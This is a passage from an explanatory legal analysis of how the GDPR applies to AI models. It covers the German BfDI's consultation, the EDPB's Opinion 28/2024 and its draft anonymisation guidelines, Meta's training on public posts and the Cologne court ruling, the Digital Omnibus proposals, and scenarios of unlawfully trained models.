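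The judgment contradicts Hamburg's technical premise, but it does not settle whether a model contains personal data. The copyright test is whether a model contains a copy of a work, whereas information is personal data under the GDPR if it relates to a person whom someone can identify by reasonable means. The judgment was also open to appeal.

### The BfDI's consultation

From 10 July to 31 August 2025, the BfDI asked companies, researchers, public bodies and civil society how they deal with personal data in AI models. In January 2026, two of its officials presented the results in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026). Of the 30 submissions they evaluated, one sixth described language models as always anonymous, one sixth described them as never anonymous, and the rest called for a risk assessment in each case. The officials noted that the view that models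 are always anonymous contradicts the Board's Opinion, yet one public body still held it. Another told the BfDI that, on principle, it treats language models as not anonymous.

The privacy researcher Ted, in *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, makes the best case for "never". Developers cannot remove all personal data from web text, because a phone number can belong to a company or a private person, and the text may not show which. Models also seem to need some memorisation to produce plausible language. Attacks keep improving, so a test can establish only the minimum a model has retained. Ted would therefore, by default, treat a language model as a database that contains personal data. He also warns against relying on average rates, because a failure for 0.01% of the people in a web-scale dataset would put half a million of them at risk.

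Industry associations objected to that comparison. Bitkom's *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) argues that models are not databases, because training serves to find patterns and structures. The internet industry association eco considers the use of a model comparable to the use of anonymised data, since its output usually contains no personal information. Even if that is true of most outputs, the Board's test concerns those that do contain personal information. The digital policy association D64 warned in its *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) that strict anonymisation could deprive language models of their ability to represent and connect knowledge about the real world.

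Respondents were split on the risk of extraction. The officials classified 37% of the answers as describing a real or high risk and 27% as describing a low one. There was more agreement on people's rights, with 76% favouring measures at system level, such as filters that block an output. Several respondents said this only treats the symptoms. To erase someone's data properly, a developer would have to delete them from the training set and retrain the model, which many consider too expensive. Methods that make a model "unlearn" single items are not yet reliable. More than half of the submissions came from business, so the percentages show little beyond how the participants were divided.

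The consultation has not produced a general rule. In its *34. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), the BfDI calls the answers a basis for its further thinking about memorised data and asks lawmakers to create specific legal bases for AI. It also published a guide for federal authorities that use language models. The guide's measures include differential privacy and filters that make extraction less likely, according to heise's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner publishes guide for AI and data protection*.

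### Whose means of identification count

A specialist with the right files may be able to use a model to identify someone when nobody else can. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) argued for a relative view, under which whether a model contains personal data depends on what the people who write the prompts and see the output could find out. The Court of Justice took a relative approach to pseudonymised data in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025.

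The case concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, not AI. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected the comments and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte. It replaced the names with codes and kept the key. The Court held that such data is not necessarily personal for every recipient. But the SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them when it collected their comments that Deloitte might receive them. This duty applied whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

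The ruling helps a company that runs a model and has no realistic way of getting personal data out of it. It does not support the main argument of the Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI), which is that the means of identification do not matter because the information in a model does not relate to anyone.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft adopted on 7 July 2026, apply the ruling generally, so data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. But if a holder is reasonably likely to pass the data on, and the Board cannot rule out that the recipient has reasonable means of identifying people, the data become personal for the holder too. The housing company in the invented case therefore could not defend publishing its model by pointing out that its own staff never extract anything from it.

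The draft also weakens several of Hamburg's points about attacks. People generally obey the law, but a legal ban does not rule out a method if there is evidence of a concrete risk that someone will use it anyway. A contractual ban is not a legal ban, so a licence that forbids users to extract training data would count for less. The Board warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation. It also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and faster, which would weaken the argument that attacks take disproportionate effort over time.

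For AI models, the crucial criterion in the draft is "No Inference". A model violates it if someone can prompt it into revealing something about a particular person that affects their rights or interests and does not simply follow from general knowledge. One way to check is to compare A(D), the result of processing the original data D, with A(D′), the result of processing the same data without Mia Müller's records. If A(D) supports a conclusion about her and A(D′) does not, the conclusion depends on her data. If both support it equally, it comes from knowledge about people in general. This comparison is a precise answer to the objection about coincidence, but for a large language model it would require training the model twice.

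A violation does not automatically make the data personal, but it calls for further analysis. The Board took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The final guidelines will replace a 2014 opinion that the Board still relied on in Opinion 28/2024, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Controllers that found a dataset anonymous under the 2014 opinion need not start again, but the Board advises them to reassess the risk from time to time.

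## Legitimate interest as a basis for AI training, and what follows from unlawful training

Training an AI model on personal data requires a legal basis, even if the finished model is anonymous. Consent is rarely practical because a company that copies text from millions of websites cannot ask everyone who appears in it. Developers therefore usually rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) GDPR, which allows processing without consent if it is necessary for a legitimate interest and the interests or rights of the people concerned do not override that interest.

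On 10 December 2024, a week before the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024, the German industry association Bitkom (2024) warned that the opinion might soon leave companies able to use legitimate interest for AI training only in exceptional cases. Otherwise, they would need consent, which people can withdraw at any time, or would have to anonymise the data, which is not always technically feasible. Bitkom also complained that the Board had not sought a real dialogue with business.

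The EDPB confirmed that no legal basis in the GDPR ranks above another, and it accepted that legitimate interest can cover both development (everything before a company puts a model to use) and deployment (everything after). But the controller must carry out and document a three-step test, and its processing must pass every step.

### The three-step test

The controller must first have a legitimate interest that is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The Board gives the examples of developing a chatbot that assists users, detecting fraud, and improving the detection of threats to an IT system. "Improving our products with AI" would probably be too vague, since authorities should expect a developer to explain what type of model it is building and what the model is meant to do. A company with a concrete product in mind should have little trouble meeting this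 requirement.

The processing must also be necessary for that interest, meaning that it serves the purpose and that no less intrusive method would achieve it just as effectively. If a model that involves no personal data would achieve the purpose, training on personal data is not necessary. For example, a model that detects cracks in photographs of welds can be trained without the welders' faces. Authorities should also check whether the amount of personal data is proportionate. This is hard to judge for a general-purpose language model, because a developer can nearly always argue that more text makes the model better. The developer also benefits from the condition "just as effectively", since an alternative that produces a noticeably worse model does not count.

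Most disputes will be about the last step, in which the controller weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. Scraping counts heavily against the controller because it collects data about many people indiscriminately, and people who feel watched may censor themselves. Processing financial and location data can have serious consequences even though Article 9 does not specially protect such data. Benefits also count, such as easier access to healthcare or education. If a company deploys a model that contains personal data, it must consider the people whose data was used for training separately from those who use the model.

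Much depends on what people could reasonably expect when the company collected their data. Authorities can consider whether the data were public, whether the person had any relationship with the company, what privacy settings the website offered, and whether the person knew the data were online. A sentence about AI training in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that people could reasonably expect their data to be used for it.

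If the balance seems to go against the controller, it can try to tip it with mitigating measures. The EDPB suggests, among others:

- waiting for a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, so that people can exercise their rights;
- letting people opt out in advance without giving reasons, whereas Article 21 GDPR requires grounds relating to their particular situation;
- erasing data on request even where the GDPR does not require it;
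- replacing names and email addresses in the training data with invented ones;
- leaving out websites that object to scraping, for instance in a robots.txt file, which tells automated programs what not to copy.

These measures count only if they go beyond what the law already requires. Deleting data that a developer should never have collected does not count. But the Board does not say when any of the measures on its list is legally required and when it goes further, and the same measure can be a duty in one case and an extra safeguard in another.

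### Meta's training on public posts

The Irish request for the Opinion followed a dispute with Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram. In March 2024 Meta told the Irish DPC that it wanted to train its language model on the data of adult users in the EU. In June it announced a start date of 26 June, but it postponed the plan after objections from the DPC and a German consumer organisation. The DPC then asked the Board for the Opinion. A judgment of the Cologne Higher Regional Court, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, describes these events.

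After the Opinion, Meta revised its plan. It announced in April 2025 that it would start training on public posts, comments, photos and videos on 27 May. On 21 May the DPC acknowledged "significant measures and improvements" and asked for a report by October, according to Agence Europe's *DPC approves use of users' public personal data for Meta AI training*.

In Germany, the HmbBfDI deals with Meta, which has an office in Hamburg. In a later German case about the same training, Meta failed to show that this office was not a branch, according to the judgment reproduced in English by PPC Land (2025). The HmbBfDI could not overrule the DPC, but Article 66 GDPR allows an authority to act alone in urgent cases. *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training* (Brandstätter, 2025) reported that the HmbBfDI had sent Meta a hearing letter, the first step towards an order that could have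 stopped training on older posts in Germany for up to three months.

The HmbBfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026) recounts that Hamburg and the DPC at first seemed to agree that legitimate interest could not cover posts from before Meta announced the training. To Hamburg's surprise, the DPC accepted legitimate interest a few days before the training began, after what Hamburg describes as minor concessions by Meta.

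Verbraucherzentrale NRW had meanwhile applied for an injunction. The Cologne court heard the HmbBfDI as an expert body on 22 May and rejected the application the next day. In these emergency proceedings, the court made only a summary assessment, and Meta only had to show that its factual claims were more likely true than not.

The court applied the three steps. It accepted Meta's interest in a chatbot adapted to regional habits. The consumer organisation argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only what users typed to its AI. The court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative and held that the law may not set conditions that are impossible to meet. The Hamburg data protection authority also accepted in principle that the training was necessary. It had doubts about especially intrusive data such as number plates and credit card numbers, but the court considered these doubts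 answered because Meta removed identifying details.

The difficult question was how to treat older posts. The court held that users had to expect AI training only on posts made from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced. Hamburg preferred 27 May 2025 as the cutoff. Both agreed that people could not have foreseen the use of their older posts, and Hamburg stressed the difference between improving an existing service and building a separate model that anyone can use. The court still allowed training on the older posts because users could object or make them private. Meta had given them about six weeks to do so.

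This is a possible reading of the Opinion, which treats expectations as important but not decisive. But it relies heavily on the opt-out, which has gaps. The HmbBfDI's advice to users, *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), explains that an objection does not cover photos of the person on someone else's account and cannot undo training that has already taken place. Bremen's authority, the LfDI Bremen, therefore urged residents to object before 27 May. The court knew that schools, kindergartens and companies could not object for their accounts, but accepted this because most of the data were already public and any one person's details were unlikely to reappear in the model's output.

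Sensitive data caused a bigger legal problem. The court was certain that Meta's dataset would contain some. It held that users had "manifestly made public" what they posted about themselves, but not what they posted about others. For data about others, it held that the ban in Article 9 applies to training only once the person concerned asks Meta to remove the data, provided that Meta is not looking for sensitive data. It took the idea from a 2019 Court of Justice ruling on search engines. The judges argued that without this limit on the ban, nobody in the EU could train generative AI on large amounts of data, although the EU wants to lead in the field.

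The comparison with search engines is weak because a search engine can remove a link when someone complains, whereas Meta can hardly take a person's data out of a trained model. People who do not know that a friend has posted about their illness also have no reason to complain. The court itself noted that a referral to the Court of Justice would have to be considered in the main proceedings.

Hamburg dropped the urgent procedure on the day the training began. It did so in agreement with the other German authorities and in view of the Cologne ruling, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order*. The authorities had not changed their minds about the substance. heise online's *Data protection officer finds Meta's AI training with user data "unbelievable"* reports that Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the BfDI at the time, said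 she had to "take a deep breath" and criticised both the court and the DPC. Computer Weekly noted after the ruling that the consumer organisations had yet to bring their main cases. According to Hamburg's annual report, the report on the training, due in October 2025, was still not available at the end of that year.

### Case-by-case balancing or specific rules

Hamburg and the DPC applied the same test to the same posts and came to different conclusions. Companies therefore cannot know in advance whether their safeguards will be enough. Users' data may already be in a model by the time a court has fully examined the case. Bitkom had asked for clear rules on balancing before the Opinion appeared, and a year later the German authorities themselves called on lawmakers to act.

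In their resolution *DSGVO-Reform* (12 December 2025), the federal and state authorities of the Datenschutzkonferenz asked for specific legal bases for AI. These could cover developing models with scraped data, including sensitive data, reusing data a company collected for other purposes to build a specialised internal model, and operating models that have memorised personal data. The authorities said the new rules should set clear conditions and prohibit some uses outright, but the resolution does not name any such uses.

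The DSK also wants lawmakers to look for protection with an equivalent effect where honouring the rights to correction or erasure would mean retraining a whole language model. The resolution does not specify what this might be, so it is difficult to tell how much protection people would lose. It is more concrete on transparency, proposing that controllers be required to tell people expressly that an AI system processes their data.

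The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus Regulation. It explained them to the Bundesrat in a letter of 2 July 2026, the European Commission's *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zu dem Beschluss des Bundesrates* (2026). Three of them matter for AI models:

- **Legitimate interest.** The GDPR would state that the development and use of AI can rest on this basis. Controllers would still have to meet all its conditions and take additional safeguards.
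- **Sensitive data.** A new exception would cover sensitive data that remain in a dataset or model unintentionally. The controller would have to try to keep them out and delete any it finds. If deletion took disproportionate effort, such as redesigning the model, it would have to prevent their disclosure and any other use.
- **The definition of personal data.** The amendment would write Court of Justice rulings into the GDPR, including the relative approach of *EDPS v SRB*.

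The change on legitimate interest would add little to the Opinion. It would settle that developers may rely on this basis, which the Board already accepts, but leave the balancing to each case, although the DSK asked for more. The exception for sensitive data would make a bigger difference, because it addresses a question that the Board left out and that the Cologne court answered with its comparison to search engines. Unlike the court's solution, it would require developers to act without waiting for a complaint.

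The Commission says it does not want to change the concept of personal data. The HmbBfDI disagrees and considers the new definition too fundamental a change for a package meant to reduce bureaucracy. It also wants any relief for AI to be put in the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, because the GDPR is supposed to apply to all technologies alike. The amendment would confirm the advantage that *EDPS v SRB* already gives companies that run someone else's model.

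In July 2026 these changes were still a proposal, and the Commission told the Bundesrat that it was willing to discuss improvements. The changes are separate from the amendments to the AI Act that took effect that month.

### Unlawful training and the three scenarios

According to the EDPB, if a developer had no valid legal basis for training, the authorities can, for example, fine it, temporarily limit processing, or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, an authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The measure must be proportionate, taking into account the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of data, and what is technically and financially feasible. Retraining the model without the unlawfully processed data may be a milder solution.

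How unlawful training affects later use of a model depends on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data. Suppose a software company in Kassel copies 200,000 CVs from a job board without a legal basis and uses them to train a model that summarises job applications. With the right prompts, the model reproduces some people's phone numbers and employment histories.

**The company uses the model itself.** In the first scenario, the company offers the summaries as an online service. If the authority orders the company to delete the unlawfully processed data, it may not keep using them in the model. Without such an order, the authority has to examine whether training and service are separate processing activities and how far the unlawful training affects the service. If the company relies on legitimate interest for the service, the unlawful training counts against it in the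 balancing test. People who posted a CV to find work did not expect it to end up in a commercial product. The service may therefore be unlawful as well.

**Another company uses the model.** In the second scenario, a hospital group acquires the model and runs it on its own servers. The group is responsible for its own processing and must make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model lawfully. It should check where the data came from, including whether they stem from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the assessment must be. A developer's declaration under the AI Act that its system complies with data protection law can help but is not conclusive. If the group relies on legitimate interest, it must also consider how serious the original infringement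 was and whether the model has filters that the group cannot remove.

The hospital can manage this for the CV model, because it can ask the developer for its source and easily recognise a copied job board as a problem. For a large language model, the HmbBfDI considers it hardly possible to prove that the training was lawful, since the data usually come from the open internet and nobody can document them completely. A buyer can still look for official findings against the developer. But if no authority has investigated the training, the absence of a finding is little evidence that it was lawful.

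**The developer makes the model anonymous first.** In the third scenario, the Kassel company removes the personal data from the model, for instance by retraining it on invented CVs, and can show that the result passes the Board's test for anonymity. The GDPR then does not apply to the operation of the model, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. The GDPR still applies when the hospital feeds new applications into the model, but the developer's breach does not weaken the hospital's legal basis for doing so.

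Hamburg had gone further in its discussion paper of July 2024, arguing that unlawful training does not make the later use of a language model unlawful, because the model stores no personal data. On this view, all large language models would have been treated like the anonymous model in the third scenario. The Board accepted this result only for models whose anonymity the controller can demonstrate.

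The HmbBfDI now writes that the Opinion replaces its theses. It also reports that German authorities, including itself, took part in intensive drafting rounds, but does not say which passages they influenced. In practice, the authority has kept part of its approach. It considers the necessary safeguards similar in all three scenarios and concentrates its checks on how an AI system prevents the extraction of personal data. This is workable for an authority that cannot reconstruct the training of every model, but it gives less weight to where the data came from than the Board does.

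The third scenario appears to reward a developer who trains a model unlawfully and anonymises it afterwards. The Kassel company could use the CVs to find out what works, make the final model anonymous and sell it to customers who need not worry about its origin. The Board replies that authorities can still act against the training and the anonymisation, even if the later use is lawful.

That reply is convincing about fines but less so about an order to erase the model, because an authority must consider the risk to the people concerned, and an anonymous model poses little. The company would probably keep its product and be deterred only if the fine exceeded the company's gain. National law can be stricter. The Board points to an Italian provision that prohibits the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

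But if every later use were unlawful, a developer that had already broken the law would have less reason to remove personal data from its model. The strict test for anonymity also limits the potential reward. A small model retrained on invented CVs might pass the test, but the BfDI considers reliable anonymisation of large language models generally impossible.
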